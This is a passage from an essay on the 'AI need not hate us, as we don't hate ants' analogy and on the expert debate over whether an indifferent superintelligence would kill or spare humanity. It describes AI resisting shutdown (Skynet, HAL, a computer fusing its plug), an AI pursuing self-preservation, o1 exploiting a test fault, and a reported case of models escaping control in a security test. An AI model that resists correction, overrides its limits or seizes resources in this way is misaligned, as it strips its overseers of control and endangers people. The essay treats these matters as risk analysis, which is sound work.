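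Hawking had put his name to other people's drafts before. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, Tegmark put together an op-ed about machine intelligence and recruited three co-authors, including Hawking. The open letter Hawking signed in 2015 was an initiative of the institute's founders and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. This is a common way to produce public statements, and it would have been especially useful to Hawking, who wrote slowly.

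Hawking probably adopted the example from Tegmark, perhaps with Tegmark's help, but the published record does not show who thought of it first. The moderators credited the answers to Hawking alone in their announcement, archived in *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), and Tegmark did the same when he posted the answers on the institute's website.

Neither man invented the contrast between malice and side effects. It also appears in Yudkowsky's chapter and in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), which predicts that advanced AI probably won't be malicious but could wipe out humanity as a "side effect" of using all available resources for its goals. In June 2015, before the Reddit session opened, Tegmark's *CBS takes on AI* (2015) praised a television report for avoiding "the tired old 'robots-will-turn-evil' message".

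### The institute's myths and facts

In the myths section, Tegmark writes that many AI researchers roll their eyes at the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". He calls the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring" and says the real worry is their competence. In the shortest version of the anthill example, he says that humans don't generally hate ants but are more intelligent than they are, so if humans want to build a dam where there is an anthill, they will build it even though it harms the ants.

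Tegmark's version leaves out much of what made Hawking's answer persuasive. It no longer puts the reader in charge of the dam or describes the project as green. Tegmark also says the ants lose because of intelligence, whereas he had told Pogue it was because of power. He defends the link between the two later in the section by arguing that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

Calling evil AI a "myth" makes the matter sound more settled than it is. Some of the myths on the page are easy to check, such as the claim that only people ignorant of AI worry about it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, worries about it. But nobody can check the motives of a superintelligence, because none exists. The Future of Life Institute states that most researchers think a superintelligent AI is unlikely to show human emotions like love or hate, but it cites no survey on this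 point. The surveys it does mention asked when human-level AI would arrive. Good arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument from evolution, support the prediction that a machine wouldn't hate people, but they don't prove it.

The introduction to the same page is also closer to the films than the anthill suggests. It describes two ways in which AI could become dangerous. In one, someone builds autonomous weapons that are very hard to switch off, so that an enemy can't disable them, and people lose control of them. Any malice in this case belongs to whoever is using the weapons. In the other, a superintelligent system with an ambitious geoengineering project damages the ecosystem as a side effect, and might "view human attempts to stop it as a threat to be met". Skynet starts its war in *Terminator 2* because people try to stop it. Soon afterwards, the page uses the anthill to illustrate both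 cases, but the analogy leaves out this resistance, since ants don't try to stop a dam.

The institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), dated four days after Hawking's answers, makes the same case without ants. Its example is an order to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs, a milder version of Yudkowsky's traffic controller. Closing all the bridges from 5 to 10 in the morning would satisfy that order. The example is less memorable than the anthill, but it shows how a goal can go wrong. The anthill doesn't show this, because the dam does exactly what its builders want and harms only the ants.

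### The passage in Hawking's last book

Hawking was still working on *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* when he died in March 2018, and it came out that October. According to Physics World's *Stephen Hawking's final book*, the publishers filled the gaps from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and completed the book with his colleagues, family and estate. The chapter on AI includes parts of several of his Reddit answers, including the one that mentions snails. It also says there is a "broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily", in a sentence almost identical to one in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter he had signed.

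Hawking's book repeats the anthill example nearly unchanged, as de Haldevang quotes it in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, but leaves out the teacher's question. On Reddit, Hawking's phrase "isn't malice" corrected a mistake that the teacher had just described. In the book, the phrase follows a prediction that superintelligent AI will turn out either extremely well or extremely badly for people, and readers aren't told who had mentioned malice.

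Earlier in the chapter, Hawking warns that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. He had used the same words in an October 2016 speech at the opening of a Cambridge research centre (Hawking 2016, *LCFI Launch*). That warning is closer to the Terminator picture than anything in his reply to the teacher.

The two passages can be reconciled by reading "will" as just a goal, of the kind a heat-seeking missile has. Such a goal can conflict with human goals, as the engineer's plans conflict with the ants' need for dry ground. Elsewhere in the chapter, Hawking writes that people will need to make sure computers have goals aligned with theirs, which fits this reading. The institute had used a similar phrase in its FAQ, where it described AI systems that "literally have a mind of their own" before discussing alignment.

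But a reader who knows the films will probably take "develop a will of its own" to mean that the machine becomes conscious and rebels. The Washington Times (2018) used an ellipsis to join the sentence containing that phrase to the one about malice and competence, and presented the result as evidence that artificially intelligent beings would soon rule.

The word "develop" also makes the remedy less certain. In his advice to the teacher, Hawking assumed that people could prevent the danger by thinking carefully about an AI's goals before building it. If an AI can acquire a new will after it is built, choosing good goals at the start may not be enough, and its makers will need a way to keep those goals in place or stop the machine.

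The chapter ends with the question of why anyone should worry about AI when humans can always pull the plug. Hawking answers with an old science fiction joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug.

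## How did Musk and others change the image?

Elon Musk was warning about AI well before he used the ant comparison, and his first comparisons came from horror stories and films. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he liked to keep an eye on AI and that there had been movies about this, "like Terminator". The Register (2014) quoted the remark in its report of what he said at MIT on 24 October, when an audience member asked him about AI. Musk guessed that it was humanity's biggest existential threat and said that "we are summoning the demon". He added that in all those stories the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, he also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he was imagining.

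The point of Musk's story is that the man with the pentagram is wrong about how much control he has. He would be just as wrong if the thing he summoned had no feelings about him. Musk's practical conclusion, that AI probably needed some regulatory oversight, doesn't depend on the demon's motives either. But people remembered the demon, and because demons are malicious, anyone who remembers only the demon will expect an AI that wants to hurt people. TechRadar was still offering Musk's line as a quote of the day in July 2026.

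### From house cats to anthills

By 2016 Musk was comparing people to pets. The journalists Kara Swisher and Walt Mossberg interviewed him on stage at the Code Conference in California on 1 June that year. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* reported him saying that even in the "benign scenario", people would be so far below an AI in intelligence that they would be like a house cat. Trusted Reviews quotes his next sentence, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." His solution was to make people more capable by connecting their brains to computers. An excerpt in *Code Conference (2016)*, on the fan site Musk Wiki, quotes him as saying that with a fast enough connection "you're no longer a house cat".

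Swisher later recalled Musk saying that AI would be too smart to hate people. The house cat fits that claim, but it leaves out the other half of Yudkowsky's sentence, that the AI doesn't love you either. Most cat owners are fond of their cats, so in the score *G* + *wA* the owner's *w* is well above zero, and the cat's life is long and comfortable. But the cat has no say in where it lives or whether it goes to the vet.

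Musk's anthill comparison can first be firmly dated to April 2018, when he appeared in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that he promoted the film on Twitter, and Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* reported that he made it free to watch online for a weekend.

GearBrain's *Elon Musk is warning about AI. Again* quotes him saying in the film that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity". He says an AI pursuing some goal would wipe people out "as a matter of course" if they were in its way, with no hard feelings. SmartCompany quotes the comparison that follows: "we don't hate ants, we're just building a road, and so, goodbye anthill."

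In the same film, Musk warns of an immortal dictator. A human dictator eventually dies, he says, but an AI would live for ever and people could never escape it. This future differs from the one with the road, because a dictator needs subjects and has to watch them, while a road builder has no use for ants.

Musk returned to the anthill on Swisher's New York Times podcast on 28 September 2020 (New York Times, *Elon Musk*, 2020). Swisher reminded him of the house cats and said that he had switched to anthills at a later meeting in his office. She didn't date that meeting, but it may have been the long interview she recorded with him on Halloween 2018, which GeekWire reported, or an earlier conversation.

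She also summarised the anthill comparison for him, more clearly than he does in the film. She said that only someone who was "kind of a jerk" would kick an anthill over, but that people building a highway simply flatten any anthill in their path. The jerk is the child with the magnifying glass, and including him makes it obvious that the road builder bears the ants no malice.

Musk answered that he had only been pointing out that AI "does not need to hate us to destroy us", a phrase that became the title of the episode. He added, "It's a risk not a prediction." The film has no such caveat, but in it Musk only describes what happens if an AI has a goal and people are in the way, and does not estimate how likely that is.

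The caveat was easy to miss. In *Elon Musk Podcast*, a blogger who signs as Tony quoted the whole exchange, including the words about risk and prediction, and then remarked that with speculation about the future, the question is rarely whether but when.

### The road and the dam

Musk's road and Hawking's dam both illustrate destruction without hatred, but they differ in what the builders may know about the ants. Musk's AI destroys humanity "without even thinking about it", and his road crew might never find out that the anthill was there. Hawking puts the reader in charge of the project, so the reader could know about the anthill and flood it anyway. Tegmark's engineer does know, having found the ants just before turning on the water.

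This affects what might save the ants. If the bulldozer driver cares slightly about ants but hasn't noticed the nest, someone could stand in front of the machine and point it out. Pointing out the nest wouldn't help at the dam if the engineer already knows about the ants and has decided that they don't matter enough.

A superintelligence would almost certainly notice eight billion people, especially since many of them would be trying to get its attention. Musk's phrase therefore makes most sense if it means "without a second thought", so that the AI knows about people but doesn't count their deaths as a reason to hesitate. On that reading, his builder is much like Hawking's.

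Hawking's dam also does more damage than Musk's road. A road takes up a narrow strip of land, and most of the ants nearby live on either side of it, like the ants in Kaku's forest, while a dam's reservoir covers the entire valley. Musk was talking about the destruction of humanity, so the dam fits his claim better than his own road does.

### Germs, a building site and a highway

In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence did not have to be "the inherently evil sci-fi version to kill us all". He thought it more probable that the machine wouldn't care about people much either way and would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. He pointed out that most goals could make use of resources that people are using now.

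Up to this point, Altman's argument is the one Yudkowsky's institute made in 2010. Altman then added that certain goals, such as self-preservation, "could clearly benefit from no humans". He compared this to washing our hands. We don't wish the bacteria and viruses any ill, he wrote, but we don't want them to get in the way of our plans.

People wash their hands to get rid of bacteria, so Altman's hand-washer has the same attitude as the householder with the ant poison in the first section, which is instrumental hostility. Within four sentences, Altman moved from a machine that kills people to get their resources to one that benefits from getting rid of them. He correctly presented both as examples of not being evil, but the second machine would have a reason to look for survivors.

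Altman thought that someone would probably give a program the goal "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, he thought a program might try to survive because that would help it achieve its other goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence, though he didn't use the term. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

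The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris used the image of ants on a building site in his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) summarises him as saying that armies of malicious robots are not the likely danger. In the talk, Harris says that people don't hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them on the pavement, but that people annihilate them without a qualm when ants seriously conflict with a human goal, such as constructing a building.

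Stepping over an ant takes some concern for it, so Harris gives his builder a *w* slightly above zero, but the concern lasts only while it requires almost no sacrifice. Harris was also less cautious than Musk about how likely the danger was, and introduced his scenario as "both terrifying and likely to occur".

In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, replaced the ants with animals in general. The Guardian's short film *Ilya* (2023) presents his interviews from the documentary. Sutskever says people love animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expects the relationship between people and fully autonomous AI to be like that by default.

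People's affection doesn't protect Sutskever's animals, just as it doesn't protect Yudkowsky and Soares's orangutans. But his warning is milder than Musk's. A highway kills some animals and cuts others off from their feeding grounds, but a species can usually survive it. The animals do permanently lose any say in the decision.

### How deliberate is the harm?

The table puts the least deliberate harm first.

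| Speaker and year | Project | Victim | Does the builder notice the harm? | Does the builder intend it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2018 and 2020 | A road | Ants | Perhaps not | No |
| Hawking, 2015 | A hydroelectric dam | Ants | Possibly | No |
| Tegmark, 2015 | A hydroelectric plant | Ants | Yes, before the flooding | No |
| Sutskever, 2019 | A highway between two cities | Animals | Yes, in general terms | No |
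| Harris, 2016 | A building | Ants | Yes | Partly, because the ants are in the way |
| Altman, 2015 | Any plan that germs could upset | Bacteria and viruses | Only in bulk, since they are invisible | Yes |

All six speakers deny hatred, but the killing they describe ranges from accident to extermination. Musk's road builder kills the ants as a side effect and would do the same work if they weren't there, whereas Altman's hand-washer washes to get rid of germs. The building site could fit either description, because a digger may crush the nest while making a hole for the foundations, or the contractor may call pest control first. Harris says "annihilate", which sounds more like pest control.

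The table isn't in chronological order. Altman's germ example dates from the same year as Hawking's dam, and Musk's road came three years later, so the comparison has not simply grown harsher with time. Speakers have picked different points on the same scale, often without mentioning it. A small change of setting can change where the ant example falls on that scale. In a 2026 television exchange, the ants were in a kitchen, where people usually kill them on purpose.

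Listeners could draw different lessons about their own safety from the ant and bacteria images. Ants that stay away from roadworks have little to fear from Musk's builder. Bacteria can't protect themselves by avoiding notice, because people who wash their hands before each meal do so whether or not they have seen any germs.

### Chimpanzees instead of ants

In his main interviews of 2026, Musk compared people to chimpanzees. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), he predicted that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he thought it unlikely that people would still be in charge in ten. He argued that if the gap between AI and people is far greater than the gap between people and chimpanzees, it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees being in charge.

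The chimpanzee comparison is about control and doesn't involve a road. The chimpanzees aren't in the way of anything, so the comparison gives no reason for harming them, and there is no need to deny that anyone hates them. Musk said he wanted AI to have good values and care about humanity. He thought an AI that was curious and sought the truth as far as possible would "foster humanity".

Musk's feelings about being a pet had changed too. When the interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that about ten years earlier he had said people would be pet Labradors at best, he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." She also recalled that in 2025, on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Musk said the risk was still not zero, but he couldn't stop AI and had decided to enjoy the ride. The News International's *Musk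 says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reported that he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped human control in a security test and hacked a start-up.

In October 2026 Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance instead of ruling them. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, which published a translation of the conversation, he reasoned that an AI with enough curiosity about the universe would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. This gives people a better position than ants, but it depends on what kind of curiosity the AI has, since scientists have studied chimpanzees in laboratory cages as well as in reserves.

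In that interview, Musk came closest to his old argument when he explained why HAL 9000 kills its crew. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them. It satisfies both by delivering them dead. In this account HAL bears the crew no ill will but does intend to kill them, which puts it at Altman's end of the table.

On Tablet magazine's podcast that December, Musk gave a further reason for keeping people alive. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he said that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable, while humans have a long record of surviving on Earth and could serve as civilisation's backup. In the formula, this reason belongs in *G*, not *w*, because the AI protects people for their usefulness to its project, and only while they remain useful. Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship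 AI as a god* (2026) reports that he again compared people to small groups of chimpanzees under observation. He also told the joke about God that ends Hawking's chapter.

Other writers still use ants. The journalist Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, thinks a superintelligence will probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. He keeps the indifference but leaves out the building project and the explicit denial of hatred. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the denial in their 2025 book but replaced ants with orangutans.

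## Would an indifferent superintelligence destroy people?

People who care nothing for ants still leave most anthills alone, because they would gain nothing by destroying them. An anthill is in danger only when sparing it would interfere with something people want to do, as it obviously does when the nest is in the path of a road or dam. Anyone who claims that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy people therefore needs to show that sparing them would interfere with its goals.

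Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to others' welfare, as in earlier sections, *L* the loss they suffer if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost to its own project of sparing them. It spares them only if

*w* × *L* > *c*

As in Yudkowsky's example about atoms, an indifferent agent would give up nothing to prevent a loss to people, whether the loss is one person's afternoon or eight billion lives. An agent with a small positive *w* might or might not prevent it, depending on the size of the loss and how much the agent would have to give up.

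An agent may also benefit from sparing people, if they are more useful to it alive. The research group AI Impacts raised this as an objection to Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that losing to a superintelligence could look like everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. In something like today's society, an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power stations and replace the chips. An indifferent AI would therefore have reason to keep people alive until its own machines could do their work, and the argument about indifference concerns what happens after that.

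### From indifference to death

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) tried to show that *c* would be above zero by then. He considered only an AI truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life, and he thought such an AI would have more than enough reasons to kill everyone.

One reason is that living things store energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use the extra energy to think faster, or to design and launch its space probes sooner.

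Even an AI that never died would have some reason to hurry if its goals required distant galaxies, because space is expanding and waiting would put some of them out of reach. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that if the expansion keeps accelerating, as most cosmologists expect, light leaving Earth today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe are that close, and the share keeps shrinking.

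An AI could also kill everyone as a side effect, without touching a human body, much as the flooding drowns the ants in Hawking's example. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would go dark and freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying in the comments, thought it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate.

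Soares also argued that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to threaten the first. He thought an AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch all of them for ever. On this argument, the AI would kill people because they might cause it trouble, as a householder kills ants, rather than because they happened to be in the way, as a road builder does.

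### Asteroids, cows and horses

The Solar System has much better sources of energy than people, but Soares argued that this gives an AI no reason to leave Earth alone, because it can harvest the biosphere as well as the asteroids and the Sun. An indifferent AI would only consider whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to collect.

Yudkowsky made the same point about sunlight a year later in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay against enthusiasts for rapid AI development. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. At Earth's distance, sunlight has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million kilometres, and Earth blocks a disc of it with a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres. The disc's area divided by the sphere's is *r*² ÷ 4*d*², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

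An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would give up that share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford $77, but that alone gives him no reason to hand it over, so he would do it only if he wanted to.

The people who bring up asteroids are right that an AI would gain relatively little from Earth. If Soares remembered his figure correctly, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond. But an agent whose *w* is zero would have reason to take even a small gain, as long as it was worth more than the effort of collecting it.

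People are far more powerful than cows and horses but have not wiped them out, which seems to be evidence against the claim that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy people. Soares replied that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. He thought cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their matter into anything more useful, and that their numbers might collapse too if people learned to grow meat in laboratories. Similarly, he expected an AI to stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

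The horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them. Soares accepted that an AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but he thought nobody knew how to build such an AI.

His answers also assume that an AI can always use more energy. An AI that needed only one solar panel would have no reason to touch the biosphere. One reply is Bostrom's agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that companies want AI that can solve hard problems, and that training for this rewards persistence.

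Yudkowsky's example was OpenAI's model o1. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program wasn't running because of a fault in the test. o1 found a second fault that let it start the program, and started it with an instruction to output the answer. This shows persistence on a task, which is weaker than wanting all of the Sun's energy. However, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require every AI to want that much. If one company built an easygoing superintelligence, he expected that company or a competitor to build a more ambitious one afterwards, because it would make more money.

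### Would slight care be enough?

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano mainly complained that Soares had put no numbers on *c*. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from people and face almost no risk of serious trouble from them.

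If sparing people takes so few resources, even a very slight preference for them to live or die would determine whether the AI spares them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Hawking's engineer had a much harder choice, because sparing the anthill would have meant giving up the dam. If moving the nest uphill had taken five minutes with a spade, many engineers would have done it. By Christiano's figures, sparing people would take proportionally even less effort, since a trillionth of a five-year building project is less than a fifth of a millisecond.

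He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, but thought the deaths were more likely to result from other causes, such as fighting between AIs, than from complete indifference.

Soares answered that his essay was only about complete indifference. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But if the AI acted on this by building an improved imitation of humanity, he would still count the original people as dead.

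The two men returned to the subject under a later essay by Soares. In it he argued that the wish for all kinds of minds to flourish is a human value, which AI systems won't pick up automatically. Christiano accepted this but objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

For this argument, he defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weaker existing agents get what they want. He estimated that humans would use more than one part in a million. It seemed to him that Soares and Yudkowsky saw a 90 per cent chance that an AI would use less than one part in a trillion. He found it striking that they could be so confident that AI would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone has been able to examine.

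Christiano argued that an AI might be at least a little kind to people. Human preferences are messy, and if an AI's are too, there are many chances for one of them to be a preference for kindness. Training would have little tendency to remove a preference that takes up only a trillionth of an agent's resources, because it barely hinders the agent. AI companies also train their systems to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave well towards users. He conceded that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if kindness significantly hindered it in training and the training went on long enough.

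Soares doubted that even humans were kind in this sense. He thought that humans who met a young alien species would be more likely to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. An AI might improve people in the same spirit until nothing they valued was left. Christiano replied that when ordinary people find that someone hates their help, they try a different kind of help rather than continue with something the other party considers as bad as murder.

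Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

### Care of the wrong kind

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their *Resources for Chapter 5* makes two central claims, one about each side of the inequality. The first is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so *c* stays above zero. The second is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount, so *w* × *L* stays at or near zero.

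Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second claim in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They grant for the sake of argument that an AI might pick up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and that it might spend perhaps a billionth of the universe on that preference. They then list ways in which this could still go badly.

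- The AI grants every human wish, until somebody wishes for the destruction of humanity.
- It decides that all living things count as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much they come to hate them.
- It copies everyone's brain into a computer and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the system rule it for ever.

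One preference could also distort another. Someone who wants to preserve nature may still want to get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them.

In the inequality, *L* is the loss as people would judge it. An AI that cares slightly, but in the wrong way, multiplies its *w* by some other quantity, such as the fall in the number of humanlike things in the universe. If it kills eight billion people and makes eight billion copies that it likes better, the fall is zero.

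Yudkowsky and Soares say that their examples are not predictions, and the list can't show how likely any of them is. People also survive in several of them, including the miserable future in which they are stuck with the values of the 2020s. The list is therefore a better answer to the hope for a good future than to Christiano's claim that people might survive. His reply about unwanted help applies here too. An AI that cared even slightly about what people want, as they themselves understand it, would avoid most of these disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this kind of care is a narrow target, and that AI companies are unlikely to hit it in a hurry.

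### The price of Earth's sunlight

Suppose an AI wants to surround the Sun with collectors and is willing to give up one part in a trillion of its resources for people. If the Sun is its only resource, leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion. This is about 450 times what the AI is willing to give up, so it would block Earth's sunlight.

If the AI has a thousand stars like the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth is only 4.5 parts in ten trillion of its resources. This is less than half its limit, so the AI leaves Earth its daylight, even though it is no kinder than before. It would start to do so at about 450 stars, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion.

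But the AI loses the same amount of light through the gap in its collectors however many stars it owns. Owning more stars changes its decision only if each extra star is worth less to it than the one before.

A paperclip maximiser values its thousandth star as much as its first, because it can make as many paperclips from either. For such an AI, *c* is always the value of 4.5 ten-billionths of one star. If it has a slight fondness for people that doesn't outweigh *c* when it owns one star, that fondness won't outweigh *c* when it owns a thousand.

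The answer is different for an AI that values each doubling of its resources equally, so that *G*, the success of its project, is the natural logarithm of what it owns. Giving up a small fraction *f* of its resources then lowers *G* by almost exactly *f*. If *w* × *L* is one trillionth, this AI takes Earth's light when it has one star but spares it when it has a thousand.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran into this problem in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where he estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power. Much of his argument is close to Christiano's. In the comments, a reader objected that an AI that cares slightly about people need not give them even a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

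Greenblatt replied that he was predicting a different sort of care, in which an agent keeps setting aside the same small share of its resources even after learning that it is extremely rich. He found this fairly natural, because even people keen on maximising the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another commenter thought this sort of care was a human quirk, and very unlikely in a superintelligence because it would interfere with so much else.

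### The value of an early start

The sunlight example also leaves out delay. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) estimates that the part of the universe within reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, an AI willing to give up one part in a trillion of what it could eventually own would accept a delay of about 44 hours, or five years if it were willing to give up one part in a billion.

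Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thought the delay would probably be less than a month. The table compares these delays with the sunlight the AI would give up.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Would an AI willing to give up one part in a trillion accept this? | Would an AI willing to give up one part in a billion? |
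| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's sunlight, if it has only the Sun | 4.5 parts in ten billion | No | Yes |
| Earth's sunlight, if it has a thousand stars | 4.5 parts in ten trillion | Yes | Yes |
| A month's delay | 1.7 parts in a hundred billion | No | Yes |
| A year's delay | 2 parts in ten billion | No | Yes |

Christiano's range for what an AI would give up by sparing people, from a billionth to a trillionth, is therefore wide enough to change the answer. An AI that would give up only a trillionth would refuse to wait even a month.

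Leaving Earth its sunlight would hardly slow the AI down. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the reachable universe. Without Earth's share, collecting that energy would take about 10 millionths of a second longer. Most of the delay from sparing people would come earlier, while the AI was still building on Earth and had to keep its mines, factories and waste heat from making the planet unlivable.

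Greenblatt pointed out that an AI that cared very slightly about people might keep them alive in a shelter but still boil the oceans. Yudkowsky calculated that 800 gigawatts would power every living human body, at 100 watts each. This is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. An AI that had only the Sun, and gave up at most a trillionth of that output, could supply the 800 gigawatts several hundred times over, though growing food would waste a good deal of the energy.

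These comparisons assume a patient AI with no serious competitors. Greenblatt listed several ways in which slight care could fail to save people from industrial expansion. An impatient AI might mind losing a month far more than losing a few distant galaxies. An AI might also never get round to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations. And if several AIs were racing each other, one that paused for a month might lose much of its share to the others, in which case sparing people would mean giving up much more than a billionth of its resources. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover.

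### Which premises are in dispute?

Greenblatt agrees with Soares about strictly indifferent AIs. If AIs had effectively all the power and no reason of any kind to keep people alive, he would expect everyone to die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. The ant comparisons therefore hold for an AI that has enough power, can always use more resources and does not care about people at all.

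The main dispute is about how likely that last condition is. In his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, including the possibility that distant civilisations would reward them for it. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which left roughly a 70 per cent chance that it would exist and protect people from industrial expansion. After allowing for other causes of death, including the takeover itself, he estimated a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs took over.

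Greenblatt called the *Notes* low-effort, and he later became less optimistic about AIs' own motives. In a comment on the *Notes*, he gave only about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs are unlikely to care even slightly in a way that would help people.

There is little evidence to settle this. Christiano argues largely from the example of humans, who are a single case and didn't get their values from AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the number of different things an AI could end up caring about, but that number doesn't show how often training would produce each one.

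People who agree that an AI would probably care a little could still disagree about whether that would save anyone. For slight care to protect people, the AI has to care about the people who already exist, and in a way they would recognise as care. It also has to keep setting aside a share of its resources for them as it grows richer, instead of putting every new star, and Earth's sunlight, to other uses.

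## Is the comparison with ants a fair one?

People could at least ask an AI to set something aside for them, which ants can't ask of a builder. Critics of the ant images also point out that people would have built the AI, whereas ants had no part in making engineers. Ants as a group have also done rather well in a world full of builders.

### Could people trade with a superintelligence?

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people instead of killing them, a common retort is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts asked why they don't. The retort seems to assume that ants have nothing worth buying, and that people could take anything worthwhile ants did have. Grace thought this was broadly wrong.

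Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks that hands can't reach, or check inside a wall for smoke. Farmers have used them against crop pests since about AD 400. People can't get most of this work by force, which would only let them kill the ants and take back a few crumbs.

Grace estimated what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She raised the price to $5 because foraging ants usually gather more than they eat. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. A colony that needs three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot moves about 70 grams a day. She guessed that the cafeteria's daily crumbs would weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could keep up. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Her figures are rough,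 and diners might object to the ants, but the ants would still be cheaper at several times the price.

According to Grace, people can't make a deal with ants because nobody can explain it to them. She acknowledged that language might not be the only obstacle, since ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But even a very simple deal would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, the householder wouldn't need poison.

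Grace concluded that the main reason people don't trade with ants would not apply to an AI and people, because they could talk to each other. She didn't think it would matter much if the AI had ideas that no human could follow, because "go over there and we won't kill you" is not a difficult idea. If the ants in Hawking's example had understood that sentence, the engineer could have told them to leave the valley before the water rose, even if they had no other skill to offer.

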